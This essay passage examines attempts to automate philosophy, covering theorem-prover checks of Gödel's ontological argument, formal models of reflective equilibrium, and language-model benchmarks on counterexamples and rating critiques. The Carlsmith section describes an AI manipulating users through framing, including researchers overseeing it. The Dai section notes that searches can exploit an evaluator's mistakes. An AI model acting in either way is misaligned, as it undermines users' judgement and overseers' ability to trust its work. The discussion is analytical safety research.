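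The researchers in these studies barely examined *sharedness*. None of them tested whether people who learned a philosophy together felt a common purpose, or whether this explained what they did next. The meat studies came closest because the students discussed the argument in groups, but the researchers measured each student's opinions and lunches, not what the group had in common.

An experiment could test all three fairly cheaply. Researchers could have some students discuss a philosophical text in groups, others read the same text alone, and a third set discuss an ordinary story in groups. A few weeks later, they could measure the students' sense of meaning, record what they had done, and see how much they gave one another in a game like the one the Agta played.

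## Attempts to write philosophical method as a procedure

Few of the teachers and writers behind these studies could have listed every step they followed to produce a philosophical argument. A programmer would need such a list. Several people have tried to write at least part of one, and they have got furthest with logic.

### Gödel's argument for God on a computer

In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote out an argument that God exists. He worked with *positive* properties, which he didn't describe in much detail, and defined a God-like being as one that has all of them. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, gave several computer programs a version of the argument by another logician, Dana Scott. In plain words, Scott's axioms are:

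- Exactly one of any property and its negation is positive.
- If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too.
- Being God-like is positive.
- Positive properties are necessarily positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

It follows that any positive property could have an instance. Suppose nothing could have some positive property. Any rule about the things that have it would then hold necessarily, because there could be no exceptions, and this includes the rule "whatever has this property lacks it". The property would imply its own negation, and both would be positive, which the first axiom rules out. Being God-like is positive, so there could be a God-like being. Such a being would have necessary existence, and the rest of the proof uses this to show that if there could be a God-like being, there must be one.

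The programs use a logic that has no words for "possibly" and "necessarily", so Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo translated sentences such as "necessarily, it is raining" into, roughly, "it is raining in every possible world". One program confirmed that Scott's axioms are consistent, and others found proofs of the theorems. The proofs also showed that the argument works in a weaker logic of possibility than the one Gödel and Scott used.

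The most surprising result was about Gödel's own notes. The argument relies on the idea of a thing's *essence*, a property that necessarily implies all the thing's other properties. Scott added that a thing must have its own essence, but Gödel's notes leave this out. In 2013 a program called LEO-II showed that without this clause the axioms contradict one another. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, trace the problem to the property of not being identical to oneself. The contradiction arises roughly like this:

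1. Nothing could have this property, so it necessarily implies every other property, again because there can't be an exception.
2. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything.
3. A thing has necessary existence only if each of its essences must have an instance.
4. This essence can't have an instance, so nothing could have necessary existence.
5. But necessary existence is positive, so something could have it.

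Philosophers had discussed Gödel's argument since the early 1970s without noticing this. LEO-II reached the odd property by what Kirchner and colleagues call blind guessing, and its proof was hard to read. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that they took a lot of time to understand and check the refutation, and had to rebuild it in a different program.

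Programs also confirmed a problem that the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had found in the argument. The axioms imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, so if it is raining today, it couldn't have been dry. Logicians call this *modal collapse*. Many philosophers conclude that at least one axiom is wrong, but the programs don't indicate which. C. Anthony Anderson weakened the first axiom and changed two definitions, while Melvin Fitting restricted what "positive" applies to. Programs confirmed that both versions avoid the collapse. A philosopher could also keep the axioms and accept the collapse, and some scholars think Gödel didn't regard it as a defect.

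A program's output settled one part of a dispute about the collapse but left another part open. Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Thiago Gomes had claimed that the collapse is unavoidable whenever the positive properties form an *ultrafilter* generated by God. An ultrafilter is, roughly, a collection that contains either each property or its negation, but never both, along with everything its members jointly imply. In *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, Benzmüller (2026) replied with a counterexample that began as the output of a program. It has two possible worlds and one individual. In each world, the positive properties are exactly those that the individual has there, so the individual is God-like in both. If it is raining in the second world but not in the first, then the rain in the second world isn't necessary, and the collapse fails.

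In this example, the property of being in a rainy world is positive in one world and not in the other. If it had to be positive in both, as Gödel's axioms require, it would have to rain in both. Benzmüller proved that, for ultrafilters as he defines them, the collapse happens exactly when positive properties are necessarily positive. Odifreddi and Gomes could answer that an ultrafilter should be the same in every world by definition, and Benzmüller accepts that they are right about Gödel's argument on that reading. They now disagree only about what to count as part of an ultrafilter, and no proof will decide that for them. (Benzmüller had help with the computer files from Claude, a language model, and says he checked every claim himself.)

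Kirchner and colleagues also wrote a whole philosophical theory, Zalta's theory of abstract objects, in a form that a computer could check. On this theory, Sherlock Holmes *encodes* the property of being a detective, which means that the property is part of what makes him the object he is. A living detective has the property in a different way. While working on the computer version, Kirchner found that a known paradox could return through certain complicated descriptions. The researchers then changed the theory so that some expressions for properties refer to nothing.

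The group also strengthened Zalta's proof that there are at least six properties. The computer model had to contain at least two possible worlds and two basic objects, so each property either applies or does not apply in each of 2 × 2 = 4 cases, which allows 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The group then proved in the theory itself that at least 16 properties exist.

In this work, people chose the axioms, translated them into logic and decided what to change when something went wrong. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo wrote that critical discussion of the concepts, definitions and axioms "remains a human responsibility". An atheist can accept that the proof is valid and still deny its premise that being God-like is positive. Chalmers thinks philosophers can nearly always avoid a conclusion by denying a premise in this way. Still, LEO-II found a mistake that experts had missed for about forty years,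 and people could check it whatever they believed about God.

### Reflective equilibrium as a formula

Many philosophers would say they choose which premises to keep by reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) found that people had discussed this method widely but hardly ever stated it exactly. They wrote a formal model of it that a computer can run. Unlike Thagard and Verbeurgt's coherence score, their model treats principles and judgements as different kinds of element.

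A person in the model has *commitments*, the statements they currently accept about a topic, and a *theory*, a set of principles meant to systematise them. The person alternately chooses the best theory for their current commitments and the best commitments for their current theory. A weighted score determines what is best, and it has these components:

- *Account*: how well the theory's consequences match the commitments.
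- *Systematicity*: how much the theory covers with few principles.
- *Faithfulness*: how close the commitments are to those the person began with.

Without faithfulness, a person could get a perfect fit by picking any simple theory and changing every judgement to match.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the adjustments work. Anna begins with these judgements about lying:

- It is wrong to lie to a customer about a car's brakes.
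- It is wrong to lie in court, even to save an innocent man.
- It is fine to pretend to like a present.
- It is fine to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding.

She can choose between a rule that lying is always wrong, a rule that a lie is wrong only if it does more harm than good, and the harm rule with an added principle against lying in court. Suppose the harm rule allows every lie here except the one about the brakes. Let account be the share of judgements that the theory matches, systematicity 1 divided by the number of principles, and faithfulness the share of her original judgements that she still holds. The score is

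0.4 × account + 0.4 × systematicity + 0.2 × faithfulness.

| Anna's theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is always wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Harm rule | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Harm rule, plus no lying in court | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |

Anna picks the harm rule. It conflicts with her judgement about lying in court, so she considers giving up that judgement. Account would rise to 1 and faithfulness would fall to 0.75, for a score of 0.95. She therefore decides that lying in court to save an innocent man is fine. No further change to her theory or judgements would raise the score, so she stops.

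A person in this example always stops eventually, because each change raises the score and there are a finite number of combinations of theories and judgements. According to *computational philosophy projects*, a page by Betz's research group DebateLab@KIT, the process in the group's own model also necessarily reaches a point where nothing changes.

A person can stop before finding the best combination. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for account, 0.2 for systematicity and 0.3 for faithfulness. Anna then prefers the harm rule with the exception for court. This rule scores 0.90 and fits all her judgements, so she stops at once. She would score 0.925 if she dropped both the exception and her judgement about court together, but she makes only one change at a time. Whether she thinks lying in court is wrong also depends on the weights, and nothing in the method determines which weights are correct.

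Beisbart and colleagues argue that adjusting commitments and theory to each other can improve the commitments, as supporters of the method have claimed. In Anna's case, though, improvement just means a higher score. Someone who is certain that perjury is wrong will think Anna's judgements got worse.

The result also depends on the judgements a person starts with. Ben agrees with Anna about every case except the one about the present, because he thinks it is wrong to pretend to like a present. With the first set of weights, the rule that lying is always wrong matches three of his judgements and scores 0.90, while the harm rule scores 0.80. He adopts the strict rule and then gives up his judgement about the murderer, which raises his score to 0.95. He now holds, as Kant notoriously did, that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer. Anna and Ben disagreed about one case at the beginning, but they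 disagree about three after both have followed the method perfectly.

Larger simulations suggest that this problem isn't confined to small examples. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) describes a separate model of a whole community. Each member was certain to reach an equilibrium, and the model included many constraints on how members deliberated, but the community still had surprising difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria. This weakens the hope that the method will lead people to the truth, since at most one of Anna and Ben can be right about the murderer. It is also a problem for the shared-meaning account, because members can end up with coherent stories that they don't share.

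In the example, someone also has to write down the possible principles before the calculation starts. Anna can't invent a new one, such as the principle that a lie is wrong only when the listener has a right to the truth, although a philosopher in her position might well think of it. Someone must also have already worked out what the harm rule implies about each lie.

*A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) describes how theorem provers can help with such connections. The user proposes a translation of an argument into logic, a program checks whether the result is valid, consistent and free of circular reasoning, and the user revises the translation until it passes. In 2019 people still had to direct the search for a translation, though work had begun on turning it into an optimisation problem that a program could solve.

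### Ruthenis on good concepts

Thane Ruthenis thinks philosophers mainly invent new concepts. In an entry for a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, he proposed that they look for good ways to divide a domain into parts that people can study separately. He calls such a division an *ontology*. Chemists, for example, divide matter into atoms and molecules, and economists describe a market in terms of agents, resources and trades.

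Ruthenis wants an ontology to be compact, to cover its whole domain and to support accurate predictions. It also has to work on cases other than the ones it was based on. Phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, failed this test. Wood gets lighter when it burns and some metals get heavier, so chemists had to give phlogiston positive weight for wood and negative weight for those metals.

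He also offers a mathematical criterion, which he takes from John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. A good high-level concept should explain why the details of a system go together. Once you know the concept's value, the details should tell you almost nothing more about one another. Suppose that half the people in a waiting room have flu. Of those with flu, 80% have a fever and 80% have a cough, and of the others, 10% have each. Within each group, the two symptoms are unrelated. In the whole room, 45% of people have a fever and 45% have a cough, so if the symptoms were unrelated there too, about 20% would have both. The actual figure is

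0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 32.5%.

A fever is evidence of a cough until you know whether the person has flu. After that, the fever is no further evidence about the cough, so "flu" is a good concept for these symptoms.

This explains rather well the pattern Russell described, in which questions leave philosophy. Once someone has found a good division, specialists can work on one part without thinking about the rest, and people stop calling that work philosophy. On this view, philosophy as a discipline is the attempt to divide up reality as a whole.

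The criterion can check a proposed concept, but Ruthenis has no procedure for finding concepts. He suspects that people try out divisions almost at random and use shortcuts to avoid hopeless ones, but nobody knows what the shortcuts are. It is also an open question how to choose the details that go into the calculation. Someone who recorded people's fevers and hat sizes, for example, probably wouldn't have found the concept of flu.

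In ethics, the choice of data is a moral question. Ruthenis would recover a society's values by summarising what its members care about, but he allows people to leave some members out, such as violent criminals. Leaving them out seems sensible, but it requires a moral judgement before the calculation begins. A slave-owning society could have left out its slaves and still got a compact summary of its values.

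The criteria also help little when rival views make the same predictions. The many-worlds interpretation and Bohm's theory predict the same results for ordinary quantum experiments, so only compactness could favour one of them. Supporters of many worlds will say that it needs fewer equations, while critics will object that it needs far more worlds. Ruthenis treats persistent disagreement as a sign that nobody has found the right division yet, but it could equally mean that one side has found it and can't convince the other.

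### Dai on confusing questions

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) starts with the idea that philosophy is what people do when a question confuses them or when they have no established method for answering it. He connects this with distributional shift, in which a person or machine meets cases unlike those they learned from. For example, someone who has learned how to treat people and dogs may not know what they owe to an insect or a piece of software. Dai thought that the machine-learning systems of the time responded to such cases more or less at random, while people can sometimes notice that a case is new, feel confused and reason about it.

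A commenter on the post suggested that ordinary probability theory could capture this feeling. If a coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row and then lands tails, someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely becomes about 40% more uncertain about the coin's bias after the tails. A machine could treat such an increase as a signal to stop and explore. This works for the coin because we know in advance that the chance of heads is some number between 0 and 1. People had no such set of possible answers when they first wondered whether software could matter morally.

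Dai thinks that philosophy may be able to solve any kind of problem but is very slow. So it makes sense for philosophers to look for faster methods. For example, they worked on logic and scientific method, and mathematicians and scientists then used the results to answer particular questions. Metaphilosophy could similarly produce faster methods for answering philosophical questions.

He compares philosophy with a kind of machine that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described. Unlike a standard computer program, which gives its answer and stops, this machine may change its answer at any time and never has to stop. It solves a problem if, after a finite number of changes, it settles on the correct answer for good.

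A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Nobody knows whether any odd number is perfect. A machine could display "no", check the odd numbers one after another, and switch to "yes" if it found a perfect one. Its final answer is certain to be right, but if it still displays "no" after a thousand years, you can't tell whether that answer is final. Philosophers seem to be in a similar position about free will, since someone could always think of a better argument.

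The comparison explains how philosophy could be reliable in the long run without ever looking finished, but it isn't evidence that philosophy is reliable. We know the number-checking machine ends up with the right answer because we know the rule it follows, and nobody has found a comparable rule for philosophers. People who argued about free will forever might never stop changing their minds, or they might settle on a wrong answer.

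Dai then considers training a machine to imitate philosophers. He divides their reasoning into three activities:

- *Proposing* new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- *Evaluating* those that people have already proposed.
- *Updating* a hidden mental state, in response to past ideas, that changes how they propose and evaluate.

Someone who reads Gettier's paper, for instance, may become suspicious of any definition of knowledge and start testing new definitions against lucky guesses. Their published work will contain the resulting arguments but not the change in what they find plausible.

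He expected evaluation to be the easiest of these to learn, because a machine could imitate people's judgements of existing arguments. Proposing is harder because there are too few examples to learn from, since ideas as original as Gettier's are rare and philosophers seldom publish the failed attempts that came before them. Updating is harder still, because nobody can observe the hidden state and show it to the machine.

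One could skip both and have a computer search for whatever arguments the learned evaluator rates highest. Dai gives this some chance of working but worries about relying on it. A search through millions of arguments would probably find some that get high ratings only because the evaluator makes mistakes. An evaluator that never updates would also keep applying the standards people had when they trained it. If philosophers in 1960 had built one from their own judgements, it might have given high ratings to definitions of knowledge that Gettier soon refuted.

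Another commenter proposed building successively better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against one another and against human reasoning not used to build them. The commenter thought people could begin to trust the models if they kept agreeing as they improved. Someone replied that all the models could fail on a class of problems nobody had thought to test. This is distributional shift again, because people would trust the models for agreeing on familiar questions and then rely on them for unfamiliar ones.

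### Does philosophy answer questions at all?

Some of Dai's readers thought he misunderstood what philosophers do. One of them wrote that philosophers are bad at answering questions but good at asking them, and at breaking a big question into pieces that a science can work on. On this view, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters, without understanding the characters, was useful because it made people think harder about what understanding is. Searle's own conclusion about computers was much less satisfactory. The commenter allowed a few exceptions, such as truth tables, where philosophers both asked a question and answered it.

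Another reader replied that the sciences grew out of philosophy, so their answers are partly philosophy's answers. As with Russell's examples, this argument depends on whether people choose to count a subject as philosophy once it has produced answers.

Some answers don't depend on that choice, however. LEO-II showed that Gödel's original axioms are inconsistent, and Stoljar's example shows that Descartes's argument about the mind fails. Both results answer questions that philosophers had asked, and those questions didn't have to become part of a new science first. But the answers are mostly negative, and the questions are much narrower than whether God exists or what the mind is. The objection is therefore too strong as a claim about all philosophy, but it describes the big questions fairly well.

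If philosophers mainly break questions into pieces, a program could be useful without settling anything, and Ruthenis's criteria would be a better target for automation than Dai's. People could check the program's work by waiting to see whether specialists made progress on the pieces, although this might take decades.

### Which steps someone could program

These attempts cover different steps of philosophical work, and they differ greatly in how exact they are.

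| Step | How exactly anyone can state it | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Check a proof | Completely | The axioms and their translation into logic |
| Find a contradiction or counterexample | Exactly, but a search may not succeed | The same, and an explanation of the result |
| Balance principles and judgements | Exactly, for a fixed list of statements | The list, the weights and the starting judgements |
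| Test a new concept | Partly | The choice of cases |
| Think of a new concept or argument | Hardly at all | Nearly everything |
| Notice that old methods don't apply | Hardly at all | Nearly everything |
| Change one's standards in response to an argument | Hardly at all | Nearly everything |

Once someone has settled which statements a step works on, people can describe the step exactly. The steps at the bottom of the table come before those statements are settled, or force people to settle them again. This supports Dai's view that philosophers have a method they can't fully explain, at least for those steps. It doesn't show that an AI couldn't perform them. People also recognise faces without being able to say how, and computers learned to do it from examples. But people can easily check whether a computer has correctly named a friend in a photograph, and few philosophical answers are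 that easy to check.

If a program only had to make stories, as in the strongest version of the shared-meaning account, its designer wouldn't need to know which premises are true. They could score a story by how well it fits together, how many members of a group accept it and what those people do afterwards. Account and systematicity already give a rough measure of fit, and researchers can measure acceptance and behaviour much as they did in the studies of meat and donations. The program could use this score to improve by trial and error, even if nobody could explain what makes a story work.

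Although the score is easier to specify, the procedure is not, because thinking of a story that will unite people is about as mysterious as thinking of a good argument. The score is also incomplete, because a questionnaire a few weeks later can't show whether a story will hold a group together for centuries, as Epicurus's did.

The designer would also have to decide who should share the story and what it should motivate them to do. If these choices were left to the program, it might score very well with a story that blames a group's troubles on its neighbours. To rule this out, the designer must first answer the ethical question of which purposes are worth having.

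## What AI systems can do in philosophy, and how it could be judged

A language model can attempt even the steps of philosophical work that nobody can state as explicit rules, because it learns from texts in which philosophers have taken those steps. Researchers have tested how well models find counterexamples and judge objections, and have recorded which philosophical views appear in the models' answers.

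### Finding counterexamples and repairing definitions

Graduate students in philosophy sometimes pass the time with a game in which one player defines a concept, another looks for a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it with 20 everyday concepts, such as friend, game and lie. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition to start each game. In one version, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for ten rounds, six times per concept.

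Some of the model's counterexamples were good. It challenged the definition "A game is an activity done for fun" with a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. All five human raters (the two researchers and three graduate students) accepted this case. They all rejected one about a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. It was supposed to show that neighbours needn't live close by, but two miles can be close in the countryside.

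The raters judged 60 counterexamples from the early rounds and accepted 32% of them on average, while Opus accepted 60%. Opus disagreed with a human rater 108 times, and in 96 of those cases Opus accepted the counterexample and the rater rejected it. For instance, Opus accepted children's make-believe as a game without fixed rules, while four of the five raters denied that make-believe without rules is a game.

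The raters often disagreed with one another too. Opus gave the same verdict as the majority of raters on 68% of the cases. Given how often each side said yes, they would have agreed on about 45% by chance, so they achieved

(0.68 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.42

of the possible improvement over chance. With individual raters, Opus scored between 0.23 and 0.46, and pairs of humans scored between 0.10 and 0.38. So Opus seems to have a reasonable sense of which counterexamples are better, but sets the bar too low.

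Extra rounds didn't help much. When models from three companies took turns for 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus rated the definitions slightly more accurate after the first two rounds, but its ratings didn't rise further. The share of counterexamples it considered valid fell from 48% to 9%. Some fall is natural, since a better definition leaves fewer counterexamples to find, but the later definitions were mostly lists of exceptions. In the games Opus played alone, the requirement that an expert understand principles was added and removed about four times in ten rounds.

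This looks like the overfitting that Williamson warns philosophers about. If most counterexamples are invalid, a player who repairs the definition after each one is mainly fitting it to mistakes. Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play the game for comparison, though, and graduate students might also be adding exceptions by round 50 as they tire.

### Judging objections

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can tell a good objection from a bad one. They collected and hand-rated 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, politics and other fields. Language models wrote about half of the critiques.

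The project depends on people being able to agree about an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism without mentioning trolley cases. Her supporters and opponents can both see that these cases are a fair objection, and that a simple version of the objection becomes weaker once she has addressed it.

One position in the collection claims to derive how someone ought to act from plain facts:

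1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, step 1 already contains an "ought". This is mistaken because step 1 only reports a belief, and someone can report that Dahlia believes in ghosts without implying that there are any. A better critique is that the "ought" is in step 2, which implies that people ought to do whatever Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts rated the mistaken critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall, while Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9.

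Cooper and colleagues scored each model on pairs of critiques of the same position. If the model puts a pair in the wrong order, its error is the difference between the human ratings, and if it rates the two equally, its error is half that difference. Reversing critiques with ratings of 0.95 and 0.05 therefore costs 0.90, but reversing 0.45 and 0.43 costs only 0.02. The table gives the average error for some of the judges:

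| Judge | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

Models that are better at other tasks were mostly better at this one. However, reasoning at length before answering made little difference. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and increased Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and chance could explain both changes. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that the training doesn't carry over to philosophy.

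Even GPT-5 agreed less closely with the main rater, Emery Cooper, than another expert did. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his ratings differed from hers by 0.139 on a measure that combines several qualities, and GPT-5's differed by about 0.208. Models released since 2025 may have closed this gap. But the scores could also overstate the models' ability. The critiques that models wrote are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, so a model could do well by recognising who wrote each critique.

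The human raters also tested their agreement on 52 critiques, and some of them spent seven or eight hours discussing these in meetings. They resolved the vast majority of their large disagreements to within 0.3. They largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. Three large disagreements remained, including one about how compelling an imagined case was. This is fairly good evidence that people can judge an argument without first settling the question, though Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have given different results.

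### Asking models for their opinions

Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that David Freeborn, a professor at its London campus, gave various AI models the PhilPapers Survey that philosophers took in 2020. He found that most models often agree with one another on questions that divide philosophers. This surprised him because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different. The models' answers also favored vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat and tended to resemble the views common among effective altruists.

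Freeborn thinks the models' training data and standing instructions may explain these answers, and he is cautious about treating the answers as beliefs. A model often plays a character that its instructions suggest, and it may change its answer if the user pushes back. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a small experiment with five older models, asked them how they would answer *if* they had opinions. DeepSeek-R1 chose Platonism about abstract objects but added that nominalism offers practical alternatives. A philosopher who gave that answer would be reporting a hesitation, but the model might have learned that balanced answers please people.

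Models can also imitate the opinions of a profession. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared simulated physicists and philosophers of science with real ones on 30 philosophical statements. The average agreement scores of the simulated and real groups differed by 8.4% for physicists and 8.9% for philosophers of science, although the model received only basic details about each simulated person, such as field and career stage.

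However, a simulated group can closely match a real group's average answer without matching its level of disagreement. If half of the real group rates a statement 0 out of 10 and the other half rates it 10, the average is 5. A simulated group in which everyone answers 5 has the same average but no disagreement. Anyone using simulated philosophers to find out which questions are controversial would therefore need to compare the spread of answers as well.

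### Persuading readers and being right

In an earlier experiment, researchers trained GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's work to test whether it could pass for him. By mid-2022, experts had tried to tell its answers from his. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how language models are changing research, reports that the model's texts were comparable to Dennett's. Professionals noticed subtle differences, but non-experts found it harder to identify the model's answers. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so a current model could probably imitate him better.

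This tests resemblance to Dennett, not correctness. If Dennett was wrong about consciousness, a perfect imitation of him would be wrong too. Similarly, a model that agrees with most philosophers on the PhilPapers questions has learned what philosophers think, which could also be wrong. On abstract objects, there is no majority view for it to copy.

Researchers could measure how well a model persuades people of false conclusions, even if the researchers don't know which conclusions are false. They could have the model write the best essay it can for Platonism and another for nominalism, then show each essay to a different group. Suppose each essay convinces 60% of readers who had no opinion before. The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one essay has led most of its readers to a false belief. Because the model was equally persuasive on both sides, its readers would have no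 reason to trust it more on the side that is right.

The ratings by Cooper and colleagues measure something between persuasion and truth. An expert who finds a hidden "ought" in step 2 learns that the argument about Aunt Dahlia fails, whatever the truth about morality is. Philosophers who could rely on a model to find such flaws would make fewer mistakes, but they would still have to decide between Platonism and nominalism after removing the bad arguments for each.

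### Carlsmith on capability and disposition

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects AIs to become good enough at philosophy eventually. He worries more about whether they will do it the way people would want. (He works at Anthropic, which develops Claude, but wrote this in a personal capacity.) Like Dai, he connects philosophy with unfamiliar cases, where people have to extend concepts such as knowledge and honesty. AIs will meet many such cases, including some that no human understands.

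Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. People agree that brainwashing someone is manipulative, but they are less sure about emotional rhetoric, and they have never dealt with a speaker who can predict almost exactly how a listener will react. Suppose an AI knows that its user will approve a plan if it describes the benefits first, and reject the plan if it describes the costs first. Whichever order it picks, it is choosing the user's answer. Asking the user which order is fairer doesn't solve the problem, because the wording of that question may also determine the reply. The AI has to extend the concept of manipulation to this case, and Carlsmith thinks that systematic mistakes in doing so could be catastrophic.

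He divides the problem into *capability*, the ability to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and *disposition*, the inclination to do that kind and no other. A superintelligent AI would have the capability almost by definition, because it would know how people would extend their own concepts, but it might lack the disposition.

Disposition may be especially hard to get right because there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that there is one correct way to extend existing moral practices to the use of pigs in medical experiments. People can still want the extension to follow their own way of reasoning, even if they can't describe it. Teaching this to an AI would be more like raising it in a particular culture than teaching it mathematics. Carlsmith also accepts that people differ in how they would reflect.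 Anna and Ben, who used the same method and came to disagree more about lying, would want different things from an AI meant to reason as they do.

Current tests make it hard to tell whether a model lacks an ability or isn't disposed to use it. Opus 4.5 may have accepted weak counterexamples because it couldn't detect their flaws, or because it was applying a more generous standard than philosophers do. Cooper and colleagues found that models avoided some, but not all, of their mistakes when given worked examples first, so at least some of the mistakes came from not using an ability the models already had.

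Carlsmith thinks people can exaggerate philosophy's importance for AI safety. An AI doesn't need a subtle theory to recognise that killing everyone is bad, and people survive most philosophical mistakes, such as a wrong view about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. He also thinks people don't have to settle now how all these questions will eventually be answered. He would first build AIs that follow instructions safely, and then use them to help with the harder philosophy. Manipulation is an exception, because the AIs that help with the research will already be able to manipulate the researchers.

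### Will philosophy lag behind the sciences?

In April 2026, an online post, *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, drew a hopeful conclusion from Williamson's view that philosophy is a science. In steps, the argument is:

1. The methods of philosophy are no further from those of other sciences than these are from one another.
2. Philosophical progress comes in small steps from thousands of researchers, and doesn't depend on a few visionaries.
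3. So an AI that could do the work of natural scientists and mathematicians could also do that of philosophers, and many copies could work on small problems at once.

The post's author isn't convinced and thinks Dai is more likely to be right. Dai argues that people understand science better than philosophy, and in a 2023 comment quoted in the post, he adds that the two fields' methods don't look very similar. He therefore found it suspicious that the same AI techniques would happen to work equally well for both. Forethought's interview with Dai also covered whether AIs' philosophical and strategic competence must fall dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

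A commenter on the post raises a related objection. Mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, a mathematical rule for making predictions that gives more weight to simpler explanations, but philosophy has nothing like these. The commenter asks why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its nature so much less well. Williamson could reply that scientists made discoveries for centuries before anyone formalised their method, and that no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. This is a reasonable answer about discovery, but it doesn't address the part of the objection that concerns AI. Developers have made the fastest progress in fields where a computer can check the answers.

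The argument's weakness is that similar methods don't guarantee similar feedback. Mathematicians and philosophers may reason similarly, but a program can check a mathematician's proof. Developers can train a model on millions of such checks, whereas the experts who rated philosophical critiques needed 5 to 15 minutes for each short one. So even if Williamson is right about the nature of philosophy, AI could still get better at mathematics first. Companies also have more to gain from a model that writes software than from one that explains free will.

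The tests give each side some support. Models that were more capable in general were also better at judging critiques, which suggests that philosophical ability improves along with other abilities. But extended reasoning, which has helped so much in mathematics, did little to improve judgments of the same critiques. Since the tests only involved judging short arguments, they provide little evidence about how well an AI could develop a new theory.

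### Judging answers that nobody can check

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is roughly a 60% chance that AIs could in principle work out the truth about major moral questions. One of his reasons is that people already know things they can't verify, such as that a star still exists after it has moved too far away to see. Evolution didn't select people for this kind of knowledge, so an AI whose designers aimed for it should be able to do better. The argument is less convincing for ethics than for distant stars, because people disagree about which moral answers they know, but it does show that a question can be answerable even when the answer can't be verified.

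He describes several ways to find out whether an AI is good at philosophy. One is to use a series of graders, each better than the last. Most people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, just as they can recognise better music than they can compose. So human philosophers could grade AIs on their reasoning, and developers could use the grades to produce AIs slightly better at philosophy than the graders. These AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. Graders would ignore whether they agreed with an answer, unless it was so bad that something must have gone wrong in the reasoning.

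The ladder is only as reliable as its rungs. Suppose that each round has a 95% chance of preserving sound standards, and that nobody corrects a mistake once it has happened. The chance that the standards are still sound after 20 rounds is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

These numbers are invented, but *The Counterexample Game* gives a reason for concern, because the AI judge accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as the human raters did. If Opus trained a successor, it might pass on its leniency, and the successor would add its own mistakes. In Forethought's interview with Bentham's Bulldog, the host Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated grading would work well enough. The two also discussed the risk that graders mark down moral conclusions for seeming weird. A grader in a slave-owning society might have marked down a sound argument for abolition for this reason.

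Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, proposes building superintelligent AIs that form their beliefs in different ways. For example, some might rely more on judgements about particular cases and others on simple principles. People would then test the AIs on verifiable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, and ask the ones that did best about philosophy.

The great advantage of this test is that its questions have right answers, but skill at verifiable questions might not transfer to questions that can't be verified. Suppose two AIs reason identically about science, but one gives great weight to animal pain and the other gives it none. They will make the same weather predictions and prove the same theorems, so no verifiable question will distinguish them. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning may not be enough in ethics without the right starting intuitions.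 He hopes that superintelligent AIs would at least avoid familiar human biases, such as caring hardly more about a million victims than about a thousand. That would help with mistakes that come from poor arithmetic or imagination, but it wouldn't settle whether animal pain matters.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests looking for agreement among different models. If several AIs reached the same answer by separate routes, this would be evidence that they had found something true. How strong the evidence is depends on how separate the routes really are. Suppose that five models answer a yes-or-no question, that each has a 70% chance of being right, and that their mistakes are independent. If all five agree, the probability that they are right is

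0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 99%.

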